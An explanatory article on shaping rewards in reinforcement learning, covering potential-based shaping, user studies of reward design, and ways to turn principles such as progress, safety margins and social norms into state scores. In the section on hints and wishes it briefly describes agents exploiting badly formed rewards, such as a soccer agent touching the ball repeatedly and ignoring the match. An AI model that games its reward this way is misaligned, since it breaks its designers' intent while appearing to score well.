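# Shaping rewards: scoring states to convey general principles of desired behaviour

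## What is a shaping reward?

A shaping reward is an extra reward that a designer adds to a task in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer scores every situation by how good it looks, and the program gains or loses extra reward based on these scores as it moves from one situation to the next. The scores can express principles such as "stay near the goal" and "keep clear of people". These principles don't specify what to do in a particular situation, so the program must learn that. Designers mostly use shaping rewards to speed up learning, and sometimes to add a preference that the task leaves out.

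### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, a number that may well be zero or negative. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes the usual simplification, in which the agent can observe the whole state and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process.

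In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and can step left or right. If it steps left from cell 1, it hits the wall and stays where it is. Cell 5 is the exit. Entering it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. Every other step earns 0. These rewards make up the base reward, which defines the task before anyone adds shaping.

The agent's aim is to make its return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number from 0 to 1) once for every step of delay:

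G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Let the discount factor be 0.9. An agent that walks straight out makes four moves and collects 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that takes one step back on the way needs six moves and gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Only the discount makes a faster route better in this task. With a factor of 1, both agents would get 1. Murphy uses a similar line of cells to show why this is a problem. The best achievable return is then the same whichever way the agent steps first, since it can always turn round and reach the goal later. A factor of 0 has the opposite problem, because only a step straight into the goal is then worth anything.

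The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from each state under a given policy. For the policy of always stepping right, the values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An agent that already had these values would hardly need to learn, because it could choose the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next cell.

A real agent starts without them, and the base reward is not much help because it is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. If the agent begins by stepping left or right at random, it needs 20 steps on average to reach the exit, which is tolerable. In a corridor of a hundred cells it would need 9,900, because the average grows roughly with the square of the length. Until the first success, every step gets the same reward of zero, good or bad. The first success doesn't help much either. A simple learner that revises its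 estimates one step at a time will credit the reward to cell 4 alone. On the next straight run the credit reaches cell 3, and on the one after that cell 2, so the agent has to find the exit several times before the estimate for its starting cell changes at all.

### From animal training to robots

Animal trainers had met the same difficulty long before. A trainer who waits for an animal to perform a complicated act before rewarding it may wait forever. The psychologist B. F. Skinner rewarded partial progress instead. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace the idea back at least to his work of 1938, and give the example of training a rat to push a lever, where Skinner found that he had to reward any movement towards the lever. In 1943, Skinner and two students shaped a pigeon by hand until it would swat a small wooden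 ball down a miniature bowling alley. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a study of shaping in zoo animals, traces the first use of the word "shaping" to Skinner's later article "How to Teach Animals" and defines the procedure as "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response". The trainer rewards whatever comes closest to the target so far, and then requires a little more.

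That last part did not fully carry over into machine learning. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of university lecture slides, describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. At first the dog earns a reward for going into the closet on hearing the word. Later it also has to go near the slippers, then pick them up, and finally bring them. A person changes the reward at each stage. Parr doubts that anyone would want to keep doing this for a robot or an algorithm. People do sometimes reward learning machines live, but a shaping reward in machine learning is usually a formula that its designer writes before training starts, and it has to cover every state the agent might reach.

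Such formulas appeared in robotics in the 1990s. Maja Mataric had four small wheeled robots learn to collect pucks and carry them home. *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996) describes the state as four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night by an internal clock. In each of the sixteen possible states, the robot had to learn which of a few ready-made behaviours to run, such as searching, homing or resting.

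The robots received rewards for events like dropping a puck at home. They also received rewards and penalties from what Mataric called progress estimators, functions that score a robot's measurable progress towards a particular goal. One switched on when a robot picked up a puck, rewarding it for getting nearer home and penalizing it for moving away. Another switched on when a robot was near another robot and rewarded it for increasing the distance between them.

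Progress estimators were meant to speed up learning and to reduce the influence of lucky accidents. A robot carrying a puck might dodge an obstacle and happen to drift into the home region. A reward for arrival alone would then strengthen dodging, even though it had nothing to do with the success. Regular rewards for approaching home dilute the effect of the accident. Mataric also observed that designers already build their knowledge of the task implicitly into the reward function, often in an ad hoc way. Progress estimators were meant to be a more principled way of doing this.

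In the same years, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, borrowed Skinner's word "shaping" for training simulated and physical robots towards a predefined behaviour. They got their best results when the training strategy and the agent's internal structure both matched the structure of that behaviour. In a later paper with two colleagues, they named the program that produces the rewards the "reinforcement program" and gave it a larger role. Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, in *Incremental Robot Shaping*, regard this program as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour, which learning translates into a working controller.

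### Three ways of paying a score

The shaping rewards discussed here start with a state score, Φ(s), which is a number the teacher assigns to each state s to indicate how good it looks. In the corridor, the teacher's principle is "nearer the exit is better", and the simplest score that expresses it is the cell's number, so cell 1 scores 1, cell 2 scores 2, and so on. This crude score ranks cells 1 to 4 in the same order as the value function for walking straight out, but the numbers are quite different. The teacher did not have to calculate any returns to choose the scores.

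The teacher still has to decide how to turn the score into a reward. People who say that they "reward the agent for being near the goal" may mean any of three rules. Under all three, the agent receives the base reward plus a shaping reward, but the rules differ in the shaping reward they give when the agent moves from state s to state s′.

- Paying the score itself: the agent earns Φ(s′) at every step, simply for being where it is.
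- Paying only the improvement: the agent earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s) when the score rises, and nothing when it stays level or falls.
- Paying the discounted change: the agent earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is negative when the score falls.

For single moves in the corridor, with the discount factor at 0.9, the rules give these shaping rewards:

| Move | Score itself | Improvement only | Discounted change |
|---|---|---|---|
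| From cell 2 forward to cell 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| From cell 3 back to cell 2 | 2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Into the wall, staying in cell 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

All three favour the step forward over the step back, but they differ in the lower rows. An agent that receives the score itself as reward gains by walking into a wall. If it receives reward only for improvement, it loses nothing by stepping back and can then earn the same reward again by repeating the step forward. Under the discounted change, it loses slightly more by stepping back than it gained by stepping forward.

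All of these rules, or close variants, are used in practice. Murphy describes a reward that is the score itself, for agents that pursue a goal given as a sentence. A neural network turns the agent's camera image into one list of numbers and the sentence into another, and the agent's reward at each step is the similarity of the two lists. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a reward close to the second rule on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The agent received a fixed reward for any step right or down and no penalty for a step left or up. Mataric's homing estimator fits none of the three rules exactly, because it gave a fixed reward for approach and a fixed penalty for retreat, whatever the distance covered.

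Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding the discounted change in score to the base reward doesn't change which policies are best under the base reward. Shaping with this property is called policy-invariant. When the teacher uses this rule, the literature calls the score a potential, by analogy with potential energy in physics. The other two rules can change which policies are best. Shaping that does so is called objective-changing, because it becomes part of the task specification whether or not the teacher intended it to.

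### A hint or a further wish

Whether that is a fault depends on what the teacher was trying to do. Devidze (2024), in a doctoral thesis on reward design, writes that a reward function should bring the agent quickly to the best behaviour and keep it from undesirable actions. A shaping reward can serve either of these separate purposes.

In the corridor, the shaping reward is a hint. The base reward already favours leaving by the exit quickly, and the teacher's score only helps the agent find out how. For a delivery robot that receives base reward for each parcel that arrives, "Nearer the address is better" is also a hint. "Keep clear of people" is a further wish, because the base reward doesn't favour giving pedestrians more room. One way to tell a hint from a wish is to imagine an agent that could instantly work out the best policy for the base reward. It would have no use for the hint,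 but the wish would matter as much as before.

Whether a principle is a hint depends on whether the base reward already encourages what the principle describes, not on how the principle is worded. If the robot's base reward includes a large penalty for collisions, "keep clear of people" is at least partly a hint about how to avoid that penalty.

The form of a shaping reward has to suit its purpose. The discounted change is the natural choice for a hint, because a badly chosen score then slows training but leaves the best policies unchanged. It is unsuitable for a wish for the same reason. If a delivery robot received "keep clear of people" as a discounted change and learned its task perfectly, it would have no more reason to give pedestrians room than if the teacher had never mentioned them. The opposite mistake is to give a hint in a form that changes the objective. Murphy mentions a soccer-playing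 agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball. Its designer presumably meant this as a hint about how to win, but the agent might learn to touch the ball repeatedly and ignore the match.

Urzelai and colleagues make a related distinction for testing a trained robot. If the robot behaves wrongly, either it has not learned what its trainers taught, or it has learned it well but they taught the wrong thing. More training may fix the first problem but won't fix the second.

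A state score is one of several things a teacher could give an agent. A demonstration, such as a recording of one walk from cell 1 to cell 5, shows good actions along a single path, so the agent has to guess what to do in states off that path. A goal specifies the state to end in ("be in cell 5") but does not rank the others. A hard constraint rules out some states or actions altogether, whereas an agent can always accept a low score if the base reward is large enough. A complete policy fixes the action in every state. For the corridor, this means writing "right" four times, but for a delivery robot in a city it means specifying an action for every street, crowd and kerb the robot could meet.

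## Why is it easier to give than a complete policy?

Scoring states is easier than writing a complete policy because the scorer only has to judge how good each situation is, without knowing where each action leads. The argument for teaching with shaping rewards depends mostly on this difference. It is plausible, but experiments so far have tested it only indirectly, and some of their results are evidence against it.

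### Judging situations instead of choosing actions

Pursuit, a standard test task, gives a sense of the scale. Two predators chase one prey on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and they succeed when one of them lands on the prey's cell. Four numbers make up the state: each predator's horizontal and vertical offset from the prey. Each number runs from −19 to 19, which gives 39 possible values and 39⁴, or about 2.3 million, states. Anyone who wrote the predators' policy as a table would have to fill in 2.3 million rows. The principle "be near the prey" fits on one line:

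Φ(s) = −(|Δx₁| + |Δy₁| + |Δx₂| + |Δy₂|)

If one predator is 3 steps from the prey and the other is 5, the state scores −8. If either predator moves one step closer, the score rises to −7.

The teacher can write this score without knowing how the prey moves. A policy is harder to write, because the best move for a predator depends on where the prey is likely to run. With the score, the agent finds that out by trial and error.

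Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as moving the burden of credit assignment from the user to the agent. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later result. Their reward function is learned from a user's feedback rather than written by hand, but they also assume that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging the answer may be no easier than finding it unless the user also gets an explanation to judge.

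To give a shaping reward, a teacher must be able to score intermediate states as well as evaluate outcomes. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but it takes a good player to judge which of two middle-game positions is better. Leike and colleagues therefore mention shaping as an option for users who already have some insight into which behaviour leads to success.

Advice about actions can require far more knowledge than scoring states. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method in which the teacher blocks bad actions before the agent takes them. Suppose the teacher can estimate the return from every action in every state to within β, and blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest in that state. The best action is never blocked, because its estimate is at most β too low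 and any other action's is at most β too high. Every action that remains is at most 4β worse than the best one. If the teacher's estimates are poor, β is large and the guarantee is weak. Rewarding the agent for the discounted change in a state score doesn't depend on the teacher's accuracy in this way.

A formula also covers states that the teacher never thought about, and it may still work after the environment changes. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change, such as actions misfiring more often, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still applies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the exit in the five-cell corridor moves from cell 5 to cell 1. The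 policy "always step right" now never reaches it, but the agent can learn again from a score equal to minus the distance to the exit. A score only carries over if the teacher wrote it in terms of what mattered, which here is reaching the exit. The score used earlier, the cell's number, fails just as the policy does.

Wide coverage also has a drawback. A formula will score a state that its author overlooked, but the score may be a bad one. Abel and colleagues point out that hand-written rewards have to be accurate wherever the agent might go.

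The teacher also doesn't need to be able to do the task. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, use this to distinguish advice from demonstration, which requires the teacher to carry out the task. For example, someone who can't fly a drone can still tell it to stay level.

Finally, the agent may find better actions than the teacher would have chosen. An agent that follows a person's example seldom does much better than that person. Leike and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents two interfaces where people tell a robot its goals and a learning algorithm works out the actions. The interfaces' designers reasoned that this might save users time and also lead the robot to a more effective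 solution.

### Short policies and awkward numbers

A policy can also be written as a formula, so comparing 2.3 million table rows with one formula isn't quite fair. "Step towards the prey along the axis on which it is farther away, or horizontally if the distances are equal" gives each predator an action in every state of Pursuit, and it takes no longer to write than the score. Najar and Chetouani include if-then rules in the general advice a teacher can give before training. A rule can also cover only part of the task. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) defines an instruction as a partial policy, which gives actions for some of the states.

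In Pursuit, a teacher can write a short policy because it is obvious which step brings a predator closer to the prey. If the grid had walls, that policy could leave a predator pushing against one indefinitely. The distance score would also be misleading there, but an agent that received it as a discounted change could still learn to go around the wall. The difference is greater for a walking robot, where "keep the torso level" is easy to score but the motor commands that keep it level are very hard to write down. Shaping is therefore easier to give mainly when the teacher can tell which situations are good but not which actions lead to them.

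Even then, the teacher has to choose numbers. If a delivery robot should both approach the address and keep clear of people, the teacher must decide how much progress a metre of clearance is worth. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 11 reinforcement learning practitioners struggle with choices of this kind in Lunar Lander, where a simulated craft has to land between two flags. The practitioners received eight ready-made reward features and only had to set the weights so that the reward matched the preferences of an expert who had compared pairs of video clips.

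All the practitioners could check whether their weights gave the higher return to the clip that the expert preferred. Six of them also saw a single number for overall agreement. These six adjusted their weights 44 times on average, and the five without the number did so 50 times. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the six who saw the number and 20% for the five who didn't. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which with five people suggests that one reward function worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. The practitioners were writing complete reward functions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to shaping. But most of those without the number still seem to have weighted the terms wrongly, even though they had expert knowledge and the right terms to work with.

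Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, objects that rewards are hard for the agent to learn from. A designer who knows that a robot should keep its balance or land smoothly turns this knowledge into rewards and penalties, and the agent then has to recover it from a long sequence of noisy numbers. Yang calls this the "reward decoding burden" and proposes teaching the agent such principles directly. In Yang's experiments, agents taught simple principles without any reward outperformed reward-based methods and needed far fewer samples. These results suggest that a reward can be an inefficient way to convey rough knowledge of the desired behaviour. They don't support writing complete policies, since Yang's teacher also gives only rough knowledge.

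### What programmers managed in 45 minutes

*Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on how hard shaping rewards are to write. In the study, 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers tried to improve a basic learner that keeps a table with one estimate for each combination of state and action, and updates only the entry it has just used.

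The participants worked with up to three methods: state abstraction, a similarity function and a shaping reward. In state abstraction, the designer merges states that seem alike, so that what the agent learns in one applies to all of them. With a similarity function, the designer rates how alike any two state-action pairs are, from 0 to 1, and what the agent learns about one applies to the other in proportion to the rating.

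The first experiment provides little evidence about shaping, because every agent came with a ready-made shaping reward and the experiment compared only the other two methods. Sixteen students worked on a simple soccer game on an 8 by 8 grid. During training, 12 of the 16 similarity functions and 3 of the 16 abstractions beat the basic learner.

In the second experiment, 32 other students used all three methods, a week apart, with 45 minutes for each. Half of them worked on Pursuit, with these results:

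| Method | Students who beat the basic learner (of 16) | Turns to catch the prey, during training | Turns after training | Mental demand (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward | 15 | 45 | 25 | 44 |
| Similarity function | 14 | 110 | 33 | 71 |
| State abstraction | 11 | 132 | 55 | 60 |
| None (basic learner) | – | 144 | 36 | – |

The first column gives the number of students whose agent did better during or at the end of training. Rosenfeld and colleagues also combined each student's shaping reward with that student's similarity function. Compared with shaping alone, the combined agents needed fewer turns during training (37) but slightly more after it (29).

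Shaping clearly did best here, and the students found it the least mentally demanding. But 14 of the 16 students simply rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey and discouraged every other move. The remaining two also rewarded the predators for keeping apart, with mixed results. On an open grid, rewarding moves towards the prey comes close to telling the agent which action to take. The students turned a principle into a working reward in 45 minutes, but they might have written a one-line policy just as quickly.

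The other 16 students worked on Super Mario Bros, where 11 of the 16 shaping rewards, 13 of the similarity functions and 10 of the abstractions failed to beat the basic learner. The game has 12 actions and 27 state variables, which in theory make more than 100 billion combinations. It also has no principle as simple as "approach the prey". Mario has to move right to reach the princess, but an agent rewarded only for moving right runs into enemies and falls into gaps. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the time limit. Each test run took up to half a minute, compared with a few seconds in Pursuit, so the students could try fewer ideas.

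The students' ratings don't support Rosenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that novices and experts alike found shaping the most suitable and intuitive technique. In Pursuit, the students gave shaping 7.1 out of 10 for suitability and abstraction 7.3, a difference too small to be significant. In Mario, shaping came last with 4.7, behind abstraction with 6.4 and similarity functions with 8.3.

In the third experiment, each of the three experts worked on one task with no time limit. All their agents beat the basic learner. The soccer expert spent about half an hour on each method and would try shaping first in future. The Pursuit expert spent about three hours on each. The Mario expert wrote a shaping reward in about two hours from two principles, that moving right is better than moving left and that Mario should not get too close to enemies and obstacles. The agent learned faster with this reward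 than with the same expert's similarity function, which had taken two and a half hours to write. These results are anecdotal because only one person worked on each task. The Mario expert had also written the similarity function first and thought that this experience made the shaping reward easier to write.

Two of the experts found that their earliest shaping functions worked best. In Pursuit, the first of about a dozen was the best. In Mario, the best was the first or second, and the functions got worse as the expert spent more time on them. Further work did improve similarity functions. If the pattern for shaping functions holds more widely, a shaping reward takes little effort to give partly because the simple version is often the best.

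The Pursuit expert also chose very small shaping rewards of ±10⁻²², compared with a base reward of 1 for catching the prey. They probably worked because this kind of learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate. When the estimates are otherwise equal, even a tiny difference decides the choice, and once the agent has learned about the real reward, the shaping no longer matters. The Lunar Lander practitioners had trouble with the weights on competing terms, but a single principle used only as a hint can be much less sensitive to scale.

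### Goals against rewards

Programmers are not typical of the people who might want to instruct a robot. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited participants online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI, and compared rewards with goals, which most people would expect to be easier. In the two main studies, 15 people wrote objectives and 15 others interpreted them.

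The tasks were small and involved no chance. One robot moved a suitcase, another stacked blocks, and a self-driving car picked up a passenger and had to keep its battery charged. Each task had four or five actions and six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". The writers watched a video of some behaviour and tried to give an objective that would produce it. To state a goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. To give a reward, they filled in a grid with the points for taking each action while each fact was true. The researchers then computed the best behaviour under those points and compared it with the video.

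| Study | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three tasks | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Follow-up with clearer videos, three tasks | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Follow-up with points for facts alone, one task | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Rewards did much better than goals in the main study, mostly because people specifying goals mistakenly listed facts that were true only along the way. For example, they ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to reach. A reward can easily include points for an intermediate fact like this. In the first follow-up, the videos showed when a fact stopped being true, and the two methods performed almost equally well.

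The second follow-up is the most relevant to state scores, because participants gave points for facts without mentioning actions. Rewards no longer did better than goals, and Rani and colleagues conclude that rewards over states alone are harder to write than rewards over states and actions. They suggest that actions help people think through a task as a procedure. This conflicts with the argument that state scores are easier to give because the teacher can leave actions out. The evidence is weak, though, because the success rate with rewards was higher than in the main study (67% against 47%), and the follow-up had different participants and only one of the three tasks.

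Rewards took more work to write than goals. In the main study, participants rated the mental demand of writing a reward at 12.7 out of 20, against 9.4 for a goal, and took 149 seconds on average instead of 82. About 87% found goals easier to specify. Rewards still took longer in the second follow-up, at 120 seconds against 84. The 15 interpreters, who had to pick which of three videos matched a given objective, were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. Their time and mental demand did not differ significantly between the two, but most of them preferred goals.

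Rani and colleagues also define two ways in which an objective can fit badly even though it is correct, meaning that the target behaviour is among the best behaviours under it:

- An objective is underspecified if some other behaviour is also best under it.
- An objective is overspecified if it is not underspecified but a smaller correct objective would also single out the target behaviour. The size of a goal is the number of facts it lists, and the size of a reward is the number of fact-action pairs with non-zero points.

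In the corridor example, if the target is to walk straight out, a reward of 1 at the exit and a discount factor of 0.9 make that the only best behaviour. With a discount factor of 1, the same reward is underspecified, because slower routes are just as good. If the teacher keeps the factor at 0.9 and adds a penalty for bumping into the wall, the objective becomes overspecified, because the penalty doesn't change the best behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is an extreme case of underspecification that makes all behaviours, including the target, equally good.

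An underspecified reward can lead to behaviour that nobody expected, while an overspecified one may rule out creative solutions. Rani and colleagues expected people to leave out too much, but of the 21 correct rewards in the main study, 16 were overspecified, 4 were underspecified and only 1 was minimal. Both definitions, though, assume that the teacher has one exact behaviour in mind. Someone who asks a robot to keep clear of people will accept many routes, so it is not a fault if the reward makes several equally good, as long as all of them are acceptable.

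Neither these experiments nor those of Rosenfeld's group show whether a shaping reward is easier to give than a policy, because no participant had to write out a whole policy for comparison. In addition, one group's participants could program, and the other group tested complete objectives in tasks small enough for participants to see every fact on one screen.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

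The alternative to writing a reward is often to show the agent what to do or to pick the better of its attempts. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares six kinds of feedback, but a program simulated the feedback, so the results don't measure how much effort each kind requires from a person.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured effort in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by choosing between pairs of movements. From their choices, the robot inferred a weighted sum of features such as the distance to a laptop or a person. This gave each state a score without anyone having to write down a number. The researchers compared these people's workload with that of 12 others who, in an earlier study, had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Choosing between movements was far less physically demanding (3.8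 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference was not statistically significant, and most of it disappeared when physical demand was left out.

Each comparison is easy, but a system may need many of them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched videos of an assistive robot and expressed their preferences in several ways. Choosing settings directly in a questionnaire took them about four minutes. Covering everything by pairwise comparison would have required 153 choices, and participants completed about 41 before the 30-minute limit. Merker and colleagues managed with 10 comparisons per task by having the robot select the most informative pairs. Direct ratings can be much quicker than comparisons when people know what they want and there are few options.

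Merker and colleagues also argue that demonstrations leave gaps partly because people have limited working memory. Someone showing a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen may keep it well away from the hot stove but pay less attention to the people in the room. A demonstrator has to remember every wish during every movement, whereas someone writing a formula has to remember each wish only once, because the formula applies in every state. However, a wish left out of the formula is missing in every state too.

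## Which general principles can be written as a score for each state?

A teacher can write a principle as a state score if the state description includes whatever the principle is about. Principles about distances, counts and safety margins are easy to write this way. Rules about the order of events or the choice of action are harder, because a state gets the same score however the agent reached it and whatever the agent does next.

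### From a sentence to a number

To turn "keep clear of people" into a score for a delivery robot, the teacher has to choose a feature and its shape, scale and weight.

The feature is the quantity to measure. The distance d to the nearest person is a sensible choice. The average distance to everyone in sight would be a poor one, because it could stay large while the robot brushed against one person, as long as the others were far away.

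The shape is the way the score depends on the feature. If the score is simply d, more distance is always better and the robot scores highest at the empty end of town. Most people would mean something more modest, such as a penalty that starts at a minimum distance D and grows as the robot comes closer:

Φ(s) = −max(0, (D − d)/D)

With D at 2 metres, the score is 0 at 2 metres or more, −0.25 at 1.5 metres, −0.5 at 1 metre and −1 on contact. If the teacher squares the fraction, the score at 1.5 metres is only about −0.06, so small intrusions lower the score very little. Brys and Taylor's tutorial slides, *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, use a squared shape for a cart balancing a pole. The score is minus the square of the pole's angle, so it is four times as negative at a tilt of four degrees as at two.

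The scale is the range of numbers the score covers. Dividing by D keeps the robot's score between −1 and 0 whether the teacher measures in metres or feet. The weight is a factor that sets how much the score counts relative to other scores and the base reward.

A reward's weight means little unless you know the reward's scale. Brys, Nowé and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, trained agents to control traffic lights using a weighted sum of two rewards, one for short delays and one for throughput (the number of cars getting through). The tuned weights were 0.04 for delay and 0.96 for throughput, but both weighted terms were about 1.6 in size after training, because the average delay was about 39 seconds and throughput was about 1.7 on the study's scale.

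Brys and Taylor call the choice of knowledge and scale the "hidden tuning problem" of shaping, because most papers involve a lot of tuning before the experiments they report. The instruction "keep clear of people" is quick to state but leaves most of these choices open.

### Seven kinds of principle

| Kind | Example | State score |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | "Get nearer the goal" | Minus the distance to the goal |
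| Milestones | "Work through the plan" | Number of subgoals reached |
| Strength of position | "Stay ahead in material" | Weighted count of own pieces minus the opponent's |
| Safety margin | "Stay 2 metres from people" | −max(0, (2 − d)/2) |
| Teamwork | "Spread out" | Distance between team-mates |
| Social norms | "Behave as people normally do" | Usually needs a score for actions too |
| Open options | "Don't do anything that can't be undone" | Needs a comparison with doing nothing |

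**Progress and milestones.** A progress score works well when getting closer to a goal usually advances the task. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) scores "reach x" as 1 minus the distance to x. The score is positive exactly when the robot is close enough to count as having reached x, and otherwise it shows how far away the robot is.

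Distance is less useful for a task like making coffee, where the agent may have to carry the cup away from the table before bringing it back full. A teacher can count completed steps instead. In plan-based reward shaping, a method by Marek Grześ and Daniel Kudenko, a planning program produces a list of high-level steps. Each state's score is the number of the step it belongs to, multiplied by a scaling factor. A pure step count stays the same until the agent reaches the next step, so it gives no guidance on how to get there. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore give credit both for each completed subtask and for partial progress on the current one.

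**Strength of position.** A game against an opponent may have no distance to measure, but players still have rules of thumb for judging who is ahead. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon combined several of them into one score. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the weights in his formula. For each feature in the table, the program subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by the feature's weight, then adds the results to get the score.

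| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Available move | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns have a negative weight because they are weaknesses. If White is a knight ahead but has two more isolated pawns and ten fewer moves than Black, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so White's advantage is worth about a pawn.

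A large enough weight makes a preference work almost like a rule. The king's weight of 200, for example, is more than the weights of all the other pieces combined, so no gain in material can make up for losing it.

Shannon intended the formula for a program that looks some moves ahead and compares the positions it could reach, not one that learns. The formula still shows how useful a rough score can be in a game that nobody can solve exactly. Shannon wrote, in a passage quoted in University of Vermont course notes, that chess has "no known simple and exact evaluating function" but that an approximate evaluation is possible.

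**Safety margins.** A safety margin usually comes with some other aim, and the teacher has to decide how to combine their scores. In a weighted sum, a high score for progress can offset a low score for safety. Jothimurugan and colleagues instead use the lower of the two scores when a robot has to satisfy two conditions at once. They score "avoid the obstacle" as the robot's distance from it.

Suppose a robot should reach a target and stay away from an obstacle. At point A, it is 0.1 from the target and 0.05 from the obstacle, which gives scores of 0.9 for the target and 0.05 for the obstacle. At point B, it is 0.5 from the target and 0.4 from the obstacle, which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.4. The sum of the two scores is higher at A (0.95 against 0.9), although the robot is almost touching the obstacle there. The minimum of the two is higher at B (0.4 against 0.05), but with the minimum, the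 robot gains nothing by improving the higher score.

**Teamwork.** A team's score can depend on where its members are relative to each other. For Pursuit, the task with two predators and one prey, Brys and colleagues wrote three such principles as scores:

- Proximity: minus the predator's distance to the prey.
- Separation: the distance between the two predators.
- Angle: the angle between the predators as seen from the prey, which is 0 when they are in the same direction and π when they are on opposite sides.

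Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, gave similar advice to simulated soccer players. In KeepAway, keepers try to hold on to the ball in a small part of the field while takers try to win it. The takers were the learners. One shaping reward encouraged them to spread out. A second gave them roles, with one tackling and the others marking opponents, and a third combined the two. Takers with shaping settled on a stable way of playing sooner than those without. With three takers against four keepers on a large field, they also ended up playing better. Devlin and colleagues warn that misleading advice could have made the final play worse.

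"Spread out" can be scored in more than one way. The separation score in Pursuit keeps rising with distance. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, a longer article by the same soccer researchers, instead describes the principle as keeping a minimum distance from team-mates. Under that version, players who are far enough apart have no reason to run to opposite corners.

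**Social norms.** Some norms are simple enough for a hand-written score, but a teacher can hardly list them all. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) tried to get them from records of human behaviour instead. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so the records can come from people whose goals are quite different from the agent's, such as shoppers or joggers.

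From these records, their method estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state. It then compares these probabilities with the agent's own, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Call this number D. The shaping reward for taking action a in state s is:

- −cₙD if the agent is likelier than people to take the action and people hardly ever take it;
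- +cₚD if the agent is less likely than people to take the action and people nearly always take it;
- 0 in all other cases.

The designer sets the weights cₙ and cₚ and the two thresholds for "hardly ever" and "nearly always". Between the thresholds, the agent is free to differ from people, and it needs that freedom if its goal is different from theirs.

In one of Wu and Lin's three simulated tasks, a robot fetches milk across a 10 by 10 grid containing 16 babies, five of them crying. Walking over a quiet baby hurts it, while walking up to a crying one soothes it. The base reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step. This objective is underspecified because all 48,620 of the shortest routes score the same, however many babies the robot walks over. With ethics shaping, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and soothed more crying ones, and it learned to fetch the milk about as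 quickly as it did without shaping. It also soothed more babies than the simulated people did, because they only reacted to babies in neighbouring cells, while the robot could learn a route that passed several.

In a driving task, the agent learned to pick up confused elderly people who had wandered into traffic. It earned slightly less base reward as a result, because the rescues required lane changes.

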